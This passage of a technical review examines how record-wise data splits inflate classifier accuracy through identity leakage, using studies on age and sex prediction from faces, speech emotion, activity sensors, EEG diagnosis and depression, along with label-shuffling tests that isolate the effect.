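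The differences between the three methods are small, at most 0.1 years under the record-wise split and 0.2 years under the subject-disjoint split, and Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error for them. They also tuned the softening and reported the best result, an advantage unavailable to hard ranking, which has no such setting. Results on other datasets still support the subject-disjoint order. Soft ranking came first, label distribution second and hard ranking last on AgeDB, which contains photographs of 568 people and was also split by person. The order was the same on two competition datasets labelled with how old people look to human judges, and hard ranking came first only in the record-wise test on MORPH.

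Some conclusions hold under both splits. Zeng and colleagues also added a training task in which the network estimated age with part of the face hidden. This reduced the error by up to 0.08 years under the record-wise split and 0.05 years under the subject-disjoint split. An improvement measured on people seen in training can therefore carry over to new people, but only a test on new people can confirm that it does.

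### Specialised loss functions on new people

Much research on age estimation consists of new *loss functions*, the formulas that measure how wrong a network's answers are during training. *Cross-entropy*, the standard loss for classification, treats each age as a separate class and ignores that 31 is closer to 30 than 60 is. Specialised losses take the order of ages into account. Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, tested whether this helps when everything else stays the same.

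They used the same type of network and prepared the photographs the same way throughout, changing only the loss function and the final layer that produces the age. Where a dataset had no official division, they made five subject-disjoint splits, each with 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They also started some networks from random values, some from training on general images, and some from further training on a large collection of faces labelled with ages.

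With either kind of prior training, none of the specialised losses was significantly better than cross-entropy across the datasets. On MORPH, with prior training on faces, cross-entropy had an error of 2.81 years and the alternatives ranged from 2.78 to 2.83. Published results from record-wise splits show much larger differences between methods. Zeng and colleagues list errors of 3.27 years for a ranking method from 2016, 2.16 for the mean-variance loss and 1.97 for a later label-distribution method. When Paplhám and Franc tested the same three ideas under equal conditions, the errors were 2.83, 2.83 and 2.82 years.

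The record-wise split may not account for all of the apparent progress. The published systems also differed in their networks, image sizes and prior training, and Paplhám and Franc did not rerun them under both splits. Image size had a much larger effect than the loss function. Reducing the photographs from 256 to 64 pixels on each side raised the error on MORPH from 2.81 to 3.33 years. Paplhám and Franc attribute the reported improvements either to random splits or to tuning for the best score on the test set.

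Specialised losses can still help. When the networks started from random values, three of these losses were significantly better than cross-entropy. Even with prior training on faces, several reduced the error by 0.2 to 0.4 years on a dataset of fewer than 8,000 photographs. A statistical test across only a few datasets can miss a benefit that appears mainly on small ones. Paplhám and Franc also used each specialised loss with its original settings, so tuning might have helped some of them.

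A good subject-disjoint score on MORPH does not guarantee accuracy on other datasets. In their tests, the cross-entropy network was off by 2.81 years on new people from MORPH but by 6.7 to 9.7 years on six other datasets. Some of those datasets are harder in themselves, but networks trained on more varied photographs handled the change of dataset better. About 80% of the MORPH photographs show African Americans, and all are police photographs taken under similar conditions.

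Sandhaus and Keller (2025) report only subject-disjoint results in *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images*, rejecting random splits because they turn age estimation into face matching. They chose datasets that identify the person in each photograph, since splitting by person requires this information. For people not seen in training, their average error was 2.47 years on MORPH and 5.27 years on a collection of celebrity photographs from the internet.

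The choice of split is especially important for their method. It makes a first estimate of the age, finds photographs of similar-looking people of about that age in the training set, and estimates how much older or younger the new face is than theirs. Under a record-wise split, the most similar face would often belong to the same person, and the method could nearly copy that person's age. Under the subject-disjoint split, where the comparison faces always belong to other people, choosing similar-looking faces instead of random ones reduced the error by only 0.03 years, from 2.50 to 2.47.

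### Sex from face templates

Sex is much easier to predict from faces than from irises. The best attacker in the tests by Öztürk and colleagues predicted sex from ordinary face templates with a balanced accuracy of 96.0% on people outside its training data. Recognising people from the training data could add at most four points to that score, because it can't exceed 100%.

Memorisation is easier to see after the researchers have removed most of the information about sex. Their method, TEMPER, replaces each template with a shorter one. They trained an attacker, a neural network, to infer sex from the shortened templates of the 8,631 people in VGGFace2. With templates of 42 numbers, the attacker was right 88.7% of the time on the people it had trained on. On 3,527 people from another collection, its balanced accuracy was 51.7%, close to chance.

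Öztürk and colleagues note that an attacker can produce this pattern by memorising the training people. A second version of TEMPER, with templates of 96 numbers, shows the same pattern. The attacker reached 95.5% accuracy on the training people and 54.1% balanced accuracy on new people. The longer templates raised the first figure by almost seven points and the second by little more than two.

The 37-point difference between 88.7% and 51.7% illustrates memorisation, but it is not a split gap, because the two measurements differ in more than the people tested. The first figure is plain accuracy and the second is balanced accuracy. This makes little difference here, because women appear in 41.4% of the training photographs, so an accuracy of 88.7% corresponds to a balanced accuracy between about 86% and 90%, depending on whether the errors are on women or men.

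The dataset also changed, and the results for age show that changing the dataset can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody in the test appeared in training. Öztürk and colleagues also ran a test within the second dataset, training attackers on half of the people and testing the attackers on the other half. The best balanced accuracy for the 42-number templates was 53.6%. The change of dataset therefore explains very little of the drop, although these attackers had far fewer people to learn from.

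A more serious problem is that the 88.7% measures how well the attacker fits its own training data. A record-wise test would use new photographs of the same people, which this comparison does not include. The attacker may have memorised some photographs instead of learning to recognise the people in them, and this would not help with new ones. It would probably still do well on new photographs, because their shortened templates would usually resemble those from the same person's earlier photographs. The shortened templates matched 81.0% of pairs from the same person, compared with 97.6% for the original templates at the same rate of false matches.

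### A dataset of 10,000 people with no measurable gap

One study of faces found no meaningful difference between the splits. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, developed a system that converts a photograph into 128 numbers and sends them over a noisy connection. The receiver uses the numbers to predict whether the person is smiling, while the system tries to prevent an attacker from inferring the person's sex. They tested it on CelebA, a dataset with about 20 photographs of each of 10,177 celebrities.

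Accuracy for smiling was 86.2% both with a random split of the photographs and after the system was retrained with a subject-disjoint split. The attacker's accuracy for sex was 54.8% with the random split and 55.7% with the subject-disjoint split. This difference was not statistically significant, and identity leakage would have made accuracy higher with the random split.

The result for smiling is unsurprising because smiling is a varying attribute. A classifier could learn what each person looks like when smiling, but smiles look similar enough on different faces that this may help very little.

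Sex is a fixed attribute, but the attacker was already close to chance under the random split, so its accuracy could hardly fall further. Eid and colleagues calculated that someone who knew only whether the person was smiling could predict sex with 58.0% accuracy, which is better than the attacker did under either split. Even without privacy protection, the attacker reached only 56.9%. The 128 numbers come from a network trained to detect smiles, and they apparently contain too little information for the attacker to recognise people or determine their sex.

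The attacker also had few photographs of each person to learn from. Eid and colleagues used 20,000 photographs to train the system and another 10,000 to train the attacker. If they drew these at random from the whole dataset, the system had about two photographs per person and the attacker had about one. The network that attacked the TEMPER templates had about 360 per person and fitted the labels of 8,631 people, so the large number of people in CelebA is not a sufficient explanation by itself.

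The comparison could also have missed a small gap, because Eid and colleagues ran the subject-disjoint version only three times, and repeated runs with the same settings typically varied by about two percentage points. A stronger test on CelebA would predict sex from the photographs themselves and use all of each person's photographs. Even then, the gap might be small because sex is easy to predict from faces.

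## Comparing the two splits on speech, movement and brain recordings

Researchers usually cut each recording of speech, movement or brain activity into many short records. A record-wise split can then put the same person, and even neighbouring seconds of one recording, in both the training and test sets. The attribute also often varies within a person, as with emotion, activity or the presence of a seizure. Identifying the person is then not enough to determine the attribute, but accuracy is still lower on new people, sometimes much lower.

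### Emotion from acted speech

The standard datasets for recognising emotion from speech contain recordings of actors speaking in one emotion after another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested seven models from five published papers on three of these datasets. RAVDESS has 1,440 clips from 24 speakers, EMO-DB has 535 clips from 10 speakers, and SAVEE has 480 clips from only four. RAVDESS covers eight emotions and the other two cover seven, so random guessing scores 12.5% on RAVDESS and 14.3% on the others.

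Baah-Mensah and Owusu used the published code where it existed, rebuilt the other models from their descriptions, and trained each model under both splits. For the record-wise split, they divided the clips at random three times (five times for one model) and averaged the results. For the subject-disjoint split, they held out four speakers at a time on RAVDESS and one at a time on EMO-DB and SAVEE. They used one more speaker for validation.

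Accuracy was lower on new speakers in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The table shows five of the seven models, with record-wise accuracy first and subject-disjoint accuracy second. The other two are variants of the convolutional network and gave similar results. "Altered copies" means that the training recipe enlarges the dataset with copies of the clips at a different pitch or speed, or with added noise.

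| Model | Altered copies | SAVEE (4 speakers) | EMO-DB (10 speakers) | RAVDESS (24 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | yes | 88.1% → 25.0% | 92.5% → 54.9% | 84.7% → 36.9% |
| EmoFormer | yes | 89.1% → 29.6% | 93.4% → 64.2% | 91.5% → 55.2% |
| Recurrent network | no | 64.4% → 33.0% | 79.0% → 60.0% | 74.2% → 52.1% |
| wav2vec2 | no | 84.4% → 58.8% | 96.8% → 89.9% | 84.7% → 70.8% |
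| Vision transformer | no | 54.9% → 33.1% | 61.7% → 53.4% | 52.4% → 38.5% |

The convolutional network nearly collapsed on SAVEE, where it fell from 88.1% to 25.0%.

The wav2vec2 model lost the least accuracy on new speakers. Its main network had already learned from 960 hours of speech without emotion labels and stays frozen, so only a small classifier on top learns to recognise emotions. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that the earlier training may have removed information about individual voices from the embeddings, but they did not test whether the embeddings can be used to identify the speaker. The small classifier may instead have too little capacity to memorise voices. The embeddings may also describe emotion better, which would raise accuracy on new speakers and reduce the gap. The model still lost almost 26 points on SAVEE, which would be surprising if its embeddings contained nothing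 about individual voices.

The vision transformer, which analyses a picture of the sound's frequencies, has small gaps for a different reason. It reached only 52% to 62% under the record-wise split. Baah-Mensah and Owusu call this near chance, although it is about four times the chance level. They conclude that the model underfits, meaning it does not learn even its training examples well. The score of such a model has little room to fall on new speakers, so a small gap does not show that the model is good.

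Even so, it did about as well as the convolutional network on new speakers in EMO-DB and RAVDESS. It did eight points better on SAVEE, though that difference could be chance because SAVEE has only four speakers. The convolutional network's lead of more than 30 points under the record-wise split disappeared on new speakers.

### Why a familiar voice helps

Baah-Mensah and Owusu overstate their results when they conclude that a substantial majority of the accuracy published for acted speech comes from recognising speakers, not emotions. In 14 of the 21 combinations, the model kept more than half of its record-wise accuracy on new speakers. Every actor also performs every emotion, so a model needs information about the emotion as well as the speaker to score 90%. The remaining question is why the model could use so much of that information only for speakers in its training data.

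One possible reason is that people express emotions differently, like Anna and Ben in the earlier example. A model trained on some of an actor's clips can learn how that actor expresses emotions and how they normally sound.

A published result suggests how much accuracy a speaker's normal voice alone can add. Pepino and colleagues, whose 2021 paper is the source of the wav2vec2 model, tested it on new speakers in RAVDESS and reached 75.7%. When they adjusted the features to each speaker's average, including the test speakers', accuracy was 84.3%. The model had still never trained on the test speakers, so the extra 8.6 points came from information about how they usually sound.

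Personal patterns matter less when emotions are easy to tell apart in anyone, so accuracy on new speakers is closer to accuracy on familiar ones. Baah-Mensah and Owusu also tested two models on only four of the EMO-DB emotions: anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. The accuracy gap shrank from 19 to 7 points for the recurrent network and from 8 to 3 points for the vision transformer.

Repeated sentences could also contribute to the gap. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) describes the RAVDESS actors as all speaking matched sentences. Each actor has 60 clips in the set that Baah-Mensah and Owusu used, or seven or eight per emotion. With a random split, a test clip will often have a very similar clip in the training set, in which the same actor speaks the same sentence in the same emotion. The model can match two angry clips this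 way without learning what makes them sound angry. The sentences alone cannot cause a gap, because they occur in both the training and test sets under either split.

The altered copies may matter more than either of these. Baah-Mensah and Owusu write that their two conditions differ only in how they divide the speakers. But they also write that the published papers made the copies before dividing the data, which puts versions of the same clip on both sides, and that their own subject-disjoint condition copies only the training clips. If their record-wise condition followed the published practice, the training set could contain a slowed-down copy of a test clip, and a classifier could match the two without recognizing the emotion.

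The size of the gaps fits this explanation. The gap averages 46 points for the four models with altered copies and 18 points for the three without. It is never below 29 points with copies or above 31.4 without them. Within each dataset, every model with copies had a larger gap than every model without. The models differ in other ways too, so the copies may not account for the whole difference.

A fourth dataset, EARS, provides a stronger hint. Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested only EmoFormer on it, using 749 clips from 107 speakers. That is exactly seven clips per speaker, presumably one for each of the seven emotions. If so, when a speaker's angry clip is in the test set, the training set has no other angry clip from that speaker, so the model cannot have learned how that person sounds when angry. EmoFormer still scored 80.4% on familiar speakers and 49.6% on new ones. Knowing the speakers' normal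 voices might explain part of the difference, but it added only nine points in the test by Pepino and colleagues. A more likely cause is altered copies of the test clips in the training set. EmoFormer also cuts clips into segments, and having segments of the same clip in both the training and test sets would have the same effect.

On SAVEE, the subject-disjoint models also had very few speakers to learn from. With one of the four speakers held out for testing and another for validation, two remain for training, although the paper's text gives the number as three. The record-wise models trained on all four. A model trained on two speakers may fail on a third because two are too few to learn a general rule from, even if it has memorised neither. But a shortage of speakers cannot explain every gap. EmoFormer lost 31 points on EARS, where it trained on dozens of speakers, and 29 on EMO-DB, where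 it trained on eight.

### Activity from phone sensors

Saeb and colleagues measured how the number of training subjects affects the gap. They used a public dataset of 30 people who carried a phone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. The dataset has 10,299 records, about 343 per person, each covering 2.56 seconds and consisting of 561 features computed from the phone's measurements of acceleration and rotation. Saeb and colleagues trained random forests on data from 2, 10 or 30 people, with 2, 10 or 30 folds, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

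Under the record-wise split, the error was about 2% with only two people and did not change significantly with more people or more folds. Under the subject-disjoint split, the error was 27% when the classifier was trained on one person and tested on another. With 30 people, it fell to 9% with two folds and about 7% with 30 folds, where the classifier was trained on 29 people at a time. The gap between the splits shrank from about 25 percentage points to 5.

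In the simulation of a fixed attribute, the gap between the two splits shrank because people became harder to recognise as their number grew. Here, the record-wise error stayed at about 2%, so the gap shrank only because the classifier became better at handling new people. Much of the original 27% error on new people must have come from learning about walking and sitting from a single person.

The 2% error may also depend on how the records overlap in time. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (Pebrianto, 2026) reused this dataset and describes its records as windows that overlap by half. With ten folds, both neighbours of a test window are in the training set about 81% of the time, and together those neighbours contain every measurement in the test window.

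In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023) argue that researchers often overlook this problem and attribute the whole gap to differences between people. They add that even windows that don't overlap can be almost identical to their neighbours, because someone who is walking or standing usually continues for a while.

A study of eating that Tello and colleagues cite shows that a classifier can score highly without recognising anyone. The study used a motion sensor at the temple and windows that did not overlap. Accuracy was 96.1% when each classifier was trained and tested on a single person, 94.4% when the researchers pooled everyone's windows and split them at random, and 89% on new people. The single-person classifiers had nobody to tell apart, so the 96.1% must reflect some combination of what eating generally looks like, each person's own way of eating, and the similarity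 of neighbouring windows.

Pebrianto found that a gap between the two splits does not require overlapping windows either. The results are in macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of each activity's records that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications of that activity that are correct, then averages over the activities. For one neural network, a random split raised macro-F1 by 0.033 on the 30-person dataset and by 0.093 on KU-HAR, which has 89 people, 18 activities and no overlapping windows.

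Overlap could still inflate scores, because the two datasets differ in other ways. KU-HAR has three times as many activities, and its participants contributed unequal amounts of data. If some of them performed only a few of the activities, a classifier could narrow down the activity by recognising the person. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for activity recognition on small devices, fixes the overlap at 50% because the gains that researchers had attributed to overlapping windows disappear when classifiers are tested on new people.

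### Alzheimer's disease and epileptic seizures

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, compared the two splits on Alzheimer's disease, which stays fixed during a recording session, and on seizures, which may last only about a minute. They reused two published network designs without tuning them.

For Alzheimer's disease, Brookshire and colleagues used EEG recordings from 49 patients with dementia and 49 people who had complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. Each person sat with open eyes for five minutes while 19 electrodes recorded the EEG. They cut the recordings into non-overlapping two-second segments, giving up to 150 per person, and used ten-fold cross-validation.

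The network labelled 99.8% of the segments correctly under the record-wise split. On new people, its accuracy was 53.0% (95% confidence interval 43.1% to 64.8%), and the interval includes the chance level of 50%. Under the simple model of recognition from earlier, these figures imply that the network recognised the person in more than 99% of the test segments.

The patients were 73.9 years old on average, and the comparison group 63.9. A subject-disjoint split would not stop a classifier from using signs of age instead of signs of disease, just as it does not stop an iris classifier from using mascara. A score so close to chance suggests that the network had learned little about age or disease. EEG may still contain information about Alzheimer's disease, since another network or a larger group of patients might give a better result.

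For seizures, Brookshire and colleagues used recordings from 14 people with epilepsy, in which an expert had marked 47 seizures. They took equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure data from each patient, about 47 minutes of each in total, and divided it into 1.5-second segments. A program that recognised only the patient would therefore be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was still higher under the record-wise split (79.1%) than on new patients (65.1%).

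| What the network predicts | Label within a person | People | Record-wise | Subject-disjoint | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | fixed | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% | 46.8 |
| Seizure | varying | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% | 14.0 |

Brookshire and colleagues give two possible reasons for the 14-point gap. The network may have learned patterns specific to each patient's seizures, or it may have benefited from training on other segments of the same seizure. The seizures lasted about a minute on average, which gives some 40 segments each, and a random split divides these between the training and test sets.

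The non-seizure data came from the beginning of each patient's recordings, which could also have contributed. The network might have learned to distinguish early from late parts of a recording, since electrode contact and alertness can change over time. A network can use such changes more easily if it has trained on segments from the same recording.

### The same networks on fixed and varying labels

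The Alzheimer's and seizure experiments differ in their networks, input and number of people, so the label may not be the only reason their gaps differ. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, because they tested the same four network designs on every task. Two tasks had fixed labels. One was to distinguish Parkinson's patients from healthy people, with 81 people in total, and the other was to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, another form of dementia and good health in 88 people. In the third task, the label varied as 106 people opened and closed their left or right fist, or imagined doing so, and the network had to tell these four conditions apart.

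Under the record-wise split, three of the four designs reached almost 100% balanced accuracy on both diseases. On new people, the best medians were 85.4% for Parkinson's disease and 58.1% for the three-way dementia task, where chance is 33.3%. For fist movements, the record-wise scores were much lower, and scores fell much less on new people. The best median on new people was 54.7%, where chance is 25%. Del Pup and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, since everyone performed all four kinds of movement.

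The record-wise split also hid large differences between the networks. One of the three designs that scored almost 100% had a median accuracy of only 53.3%, close to chance, when detecting Parkinson's disease in new people, while the smallest design reached 85.4%. All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because Del Pup and colleagues used the same held-out data to decide when to stop training and to measure accuracy.

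The disease and fist-movement tasks differed in the kind of record as well as the label. For the diseases, Del Pup and colleagues cut continuous recordings into consecutive four-second windows, so a test window usually had close neighbours in the training set. For fist movements, each record was a separate attempt of about four seconds. The smaller gap for fist movements could therefore come partly from having fewer near-copies in the training set.

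*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for decoding EEG from new people, also treats the two kinds of label as separate problems. It adds that networks rarely rely only on memorising individuals, since accuracy on new people is often above chance even when the label is fixed for each person.

### Familiar and new people in pretrained EEG encoders

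Some EEG networks, called encoders, are pretrained on large collections of recordings to produce embeddings that can be used for other tasks. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) measured what the embeddings of three such encoders reveal, and reported results separately for familiar and new people. The attribute was the strength of the different frequencies in a window of EEG. Although this is a property of the window, each person has a characteristic pattern of brain rhythms, so a decoder that recognises the person can guess the attribute well from their usual pattern.

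Tai trained decoders to predict the frequencies from the embeddings, calculated the correlation between the predictions and the true values, and subtracted the best correlation a decoder achieved with random or shuffled embeddings. A score of zero therefore means that the decoders did no better with the real embeddings than with the random or shuffled ones. The last column of the table shows how often an embedding was closest to the average embedding of the person it came from.

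| Encoder and recordings | People | Score, familiar people | Score, new people | Right person identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, movement task | 20 | 0.753 | 0.399 | 95% |
| LaBraM, movement task | 20 | 0.487 | 0.284 | 76% |
| EEGPT, movement task | 20 | 0.547 | 0.387 | 47% |
| LaBraM, sleep | 13 | 0.482 | 0.451 | 20% |

The score was higher for familiar people in all eight of Tai's settings. In these four, the better an embedding identified people, the more the score fell on new people. This is consistent with recognition causing the difference, but the pattern is less regular across the other recordings, and Tai did not vary identity while holding everything else constant.

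Neighbouring windows do not seem to cause the higher scores for familiar people. In one set of runs, BIOT scored 0.841 on familiar people whether the test windows were chosen at random or separated in time from the training windows, and about 0.48 on new people. But the recordings last only about two minutes, so the separation was short, and session conditions such as electrode contact would have stayed much the same.

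Much of the information in the embeddings does carry over to new people. Tai trained a simple classifier on LaBraM's embeddings of sleep recordings from eight people to recognise five stages of sleep. On five other people, its balanced accuracy was 50.9%, where chance is 20%. Tai also trained decoders on one encoder's embeddings and applied them to another encoder's after a linear conversion. The decoders still predicted the frequencies for new people, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44 for the six pairings, so they had not only memorised the people they were trained on.

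### One gap, several possible causes

A gap between the two splits shows that a score depends on having seen the test people before, but not why. Holding out a person also removes from the training data the neighbouring seconds of the recording, the rest of the same seizure, any altered copies, and all information about how that person normally sounds or moves.

A third kind of test, which holds out whole recordings but keeps the same people, could separate some of these causes. The classifier would have trained on other recordings of each person, but not on windows neighbouring the test windows. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026), a study of activity recognition, distinguishes accuracy on a future recording of the same people from accuracy on a new person. The comparisons of emotion, activity and seizures above do not include this kind of test. Such a test still could not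 distinguish a classifier that has memorised a person's label from one that has learned how a disease or emotion appears in that person.

The two scores alone also do not establish which is closer to the truth. Del Pup and colleagues acknowledge that one split may overstate accuracy or the other may understate it. A subject-disjoint split can understate a method's potential accuracy when it leaves only one or two people to learn from, as in the smallest activity test and on SAVEE. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the amount of training data equal under both splits, as *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) does for depression in speech.

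## Experiments that isolate the effect of identity

A classifier can score higher when the test people also appear in the training data, either because it recognises them or because holding them out leaves less data to train on. Researchers have separated these two causes by keeping the amount of training data constant, or by replacing the real attribute with a meaningless one that a classifier can predict only by recognising people.

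### The underfitting objection

In a published exchange between Saeb and colleagues and their two reviewers (Little and colleagues, 2017), Max Little argued that missing data might explain the gap between the splits. He accepted that a flexible classifier can learn to recognise people instead of a disease, but argued that a subject-disjoint split does not fix this and can make the test unreliable.

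Cross-validation assumes that training and test records are independent draws from the same distribution. Little describes a model in which a random split of the records meets this condition even though each person is distinctive. The model generates each record by picking one of the people at random, then drawing a value from that person's own distribution. One person's records resemble each other, but none of them depends on another. A random split of the records gives the training and test sets the same mixture of people, whereas a split by person gives them different people and therefore different distributions.

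Holding out a whole person may make a classifier *underfit*. If all the records that show some part of the link between voice and disease belong to that person, no classifier can learn that part. On this view, the subject-disjoint score may be too low and the record-wise score right. To support his model, Little uses voice recordings from a study of Parkinson's disease. For the feature he plots, every person's values had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's. Successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average), so he saw no sign that one record depended on another.

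In this model, every test record comes from someone already in the dataset, so the record-wise score correctly predicts accuracy on further records from the same people. But a diagnostic test is for new patients. Saeb and colleagues reply that if researchers recruit participants at random from the target population, a held-out participant is in practice like any future patient. A future patient's records will also be missing from the training data, so the mismatch that Little describes would occur in the clinic too.

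Identity leakage can also occur when records are independent. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used Little's model to simulate people who differed only in their personal averages, and the record-wise AUC was high even though there was no disease to detect.

Little also argues that researchers should fix the confound, the misleading link between identity and diagnosis, rather than change the split. For example, if all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a classifier could detect age instead of disease under either split. He worries that everyone would trust such a result because the researchers had used the prescribed split. He suggests running both splits and treating an unexpected difference between their results as a sign that identity may be a confound.

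Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agrees that changing the split can measure the effect of a confound but not remove it. In one study he describes, researchers predicted people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement alters the images. To show that the prediction did not depend on movement, the researchers tested it on a group chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. Varoquaux accepts that holding out people can cause underfitting, but he still thinks the intended use should determine the split, so a classifier meant for new patients needs to be tested on patients it has not seen.

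Saeb and colleagues concede that a subject-disjoint score can also be too high, because developers see the test results and adjust their algorithms in response. They still consider record-wise scores unacceptable for diagnosis.

The exchange did not establish how much of a typical gap comes from recognition and how much from underfitting. Little pointed out that the evidence consisted only of error rates, which both explanations predict.

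### Keeping the training set the same size

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* describes an experiment that varies whether the test speakers also appear in the training data, while keeping the test set and the amount of training data fixed. The researchers used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of clinical interviews with 189 people, each interviewed once for 5 to 20 minutes. A questionnaire score classified 56 people as depressed and 133 as not depressed. The researchers removed the interviewer's speech and joined every five consecutive utterances into one segment, which gave 6,545 segments.

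They then randomly divided the speakers into a group of 151, with 5,117 segments, and a group of 38, with 1,428 segments. They split the smaller group's segments in half within each speaker. One half, 714 segments, was the test set for every experiment. The other half was available for training:

| Training set | Segments from the 151 other speakers | Segments from the 38 test speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
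| A: new speakers | 5,117 | 0 | 5,117 |
| B: familiar speakers | 4,403 | 714 | 5,117 |

Only 14% of the training data differs between A and B. The researchers trained the same networks on each set. Each network was built on wav2vec 2.0, the pretrained speech network from the emotion experiments. One design used only the last layer of wav2vec 2.0, and another combined all its layers. They either kept wav2vec 2.0 frozen or fine-tuned it by training part of it further on the depression task.

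They also tried *adversarial training*, in which a second classifier is trained to identify the speaker from the network's embeddings while the network is trained to make this harder. The last column of the table gives speaker identification accuracy after training on set B, where guessing would be right 2.6% of the time.

| Network | Adversarial training | Depression, familiar speakers | Depression, new speakers | Speaker identified |
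|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, frozen | no | 76.75% | 54.06% | 95.94% |
| Last layer, frozen | yes | 75.85% | 57.59% | 93.78% |
| Last layer, fine-tuned | no | 97.65% | 58.74% | 90.95% |
| Last layer, fine-tuned | yes | 94.78% | 62.36% | 67.25% |
| All layers, frozen | no | 76.26% | 64.47% | 96.22% |
| All layers, frozen | yes | 79.55% | 55.90% | 89.36% |
| All layers, fine-tuned | no | 98.31% | 70.31% | 94.96% |
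| All layers, fine-tuned | yes | 96.49% | 66.57% | 88.66% |

The fine-tuned last-layer network correctly classified 97.65% of segments from familiar speakers and 58.74% from new ones. Under the simple model of recognition described earlier, this 39-point gap implies that the network recognised the speaker in about 94% of test segments, which is close to the measured identification rate of 90.95%.

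The frozen networks identified speakers at least as well as the fine-tuned ones but reached only about 76% on depression in familiar speakers. Embeddings can therefore contain information about who is speaking that the depression classifier does not fully use. The classifier on top of the frozen network was a single linear layer, which may have been too simple to learn a separate label for each speaker. Fine-tuning let the network adjust its embeddings to fit the speakers' labels.

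Adversarial training helped little. In the fine-tuned last-layer network, it reduced speaker identification from 91% to 67%, but accuracy was still 32 points higher on familiar speakers than on new ones. A network can repeat the right label without identifying the exact speaker, because if it mistakes one depressed speaker for another, the label is still correct. Adversarial training raised accuracy on new speakers by about 3.5 points in two of the four comparisons and lowered it by 3.7 and 8.6 points in the other two.

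### How good is 58.74%?

The score on new speakers is hard to interpret because the paper does not report the majority-class baseline for the test set. An irregular result from another network gives a clue to that baseline. This network combined XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, with hand-designed sound features. After fine-tuning and adversarial training, it had an accuracy of 54.76% and a reported macro-F1 of 0.7077 on both familiar and new speakers.

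Macro-F1 cannot be higher than accuracy with two classes, so 0.7077 must be some other measure. It matches the F1 score for one class when a classifier always predicts that class: 2 × 0.5476 / (1 + 0.5476) = 0.7077. The network was probably predicting the same class for every segment, in which case 54.76% is the share of test segments in the larger class (391 of 714).

If so, 58.74% is only four points above the baseline. Each speaker contributes about 19 test segments, so the difference is equivalent to classifying one or two more of the 38 speakers correctly. If the test set instead had the same mix as the whole dataset, where 70% of people are not depressed, the network did worse than always answering "not depressed". Either way, the score is weak evidence that the network learned anything about depression that applies to new speakers.

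The fine-tuned all-layers network did better, at 70.31%, but its reported macro-F1 is also impossibly high for its accuracy, so this result needs checking too. The XLS-R networks identified the speaker in only 5% to 10% of segments and had gaps of at most about eight points. The researchers take this as further evidence that large gaps require recognizing the speaker, but several of these results are irregular, and the networks were poor at detecting depression in anyone.

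The experiment rules out a smaller training set as the cause of the 39-point gap. It does not rule out Little's more specific objection, because training set A still lacks the test speakers' own data. If depression sounds different in each person, a network might need examples from that person to detect it. The design also cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the recording, because each person gave only one interview, so segments from the same speaker also share a microphone, a room and a conversation.

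### Shuffling diagnoses between people

A test that removes the disease from the labels can answer the more specific objection. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, illustrate it with eight people who each contribute two records. Four have the disease ("case") and four do not ("control"). The procedure is:

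1. Split the records so that one record from each person is in the training set and the other is in the test set.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, and give both of a person's records the same new label.
3. Train a classifier on the shuffled labels and score it against the shuffled labels in the test set.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times, and collect the scores.

One shuffle might look like this:

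| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label | case | case | case | case | control | control | control | control |
| Shuffled label, both records | case | control | control | case | case | control | control | case |

The shuffled labels match the real diagnosis for persons 1, 4, 6 and 7 and contradict it for the other four. A perfect detector of the disease would therefore score 50%, while a classifier that recognises people would score 100%, because each person's label is the same in the training and test sets. Other shuffles can match more or fewer of the real diagnoses, so the researchers repeat the process.

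The collected scores form a *null distribution*, the range of scores to expect when the labels contain no information about the disease. If its centre is above chance, the classifier is using identity to predict the labels. Underfitting can lower a score on new people, but it cannot raise scores above chance when the labels are randomly assigned.

Comparing the real score with the null distribution gives a second result, the p-value, which is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. A small p-value suggests the classifier learned something about the disease as well as about the people.

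A large p-value does not show that the classifier learned nothing about the disease, because strong recognition can make its scores on real and shuffled labels nearly equal. In the simple model of recognition, where q is the rate of recognition and a is the accuracy without it, the classifier scores q + (1 − q)a on the real labels and q + (1 − q)/2 on shuffled ones. The difference is (1 − q)(a − ½). If a is 75%, the difference is 5 points when q is 0.8 but only half a point when q is 0.98.

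Chaibub Neto and colleagues also proposed a formal test for identity leakage in their 2017 paper. They shuffle the features between records, which breaks the link between features and people, and then repeat the label-shuffling procedure. With 1,000 feature shuffles and 300 label shuffles for each, the test requires training 300,000 classifiers. Finding the centre of the ordinary null distribution takes much less computation and usually makes strong leakage obvious.

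### Parkinson's disease from voice and tapping

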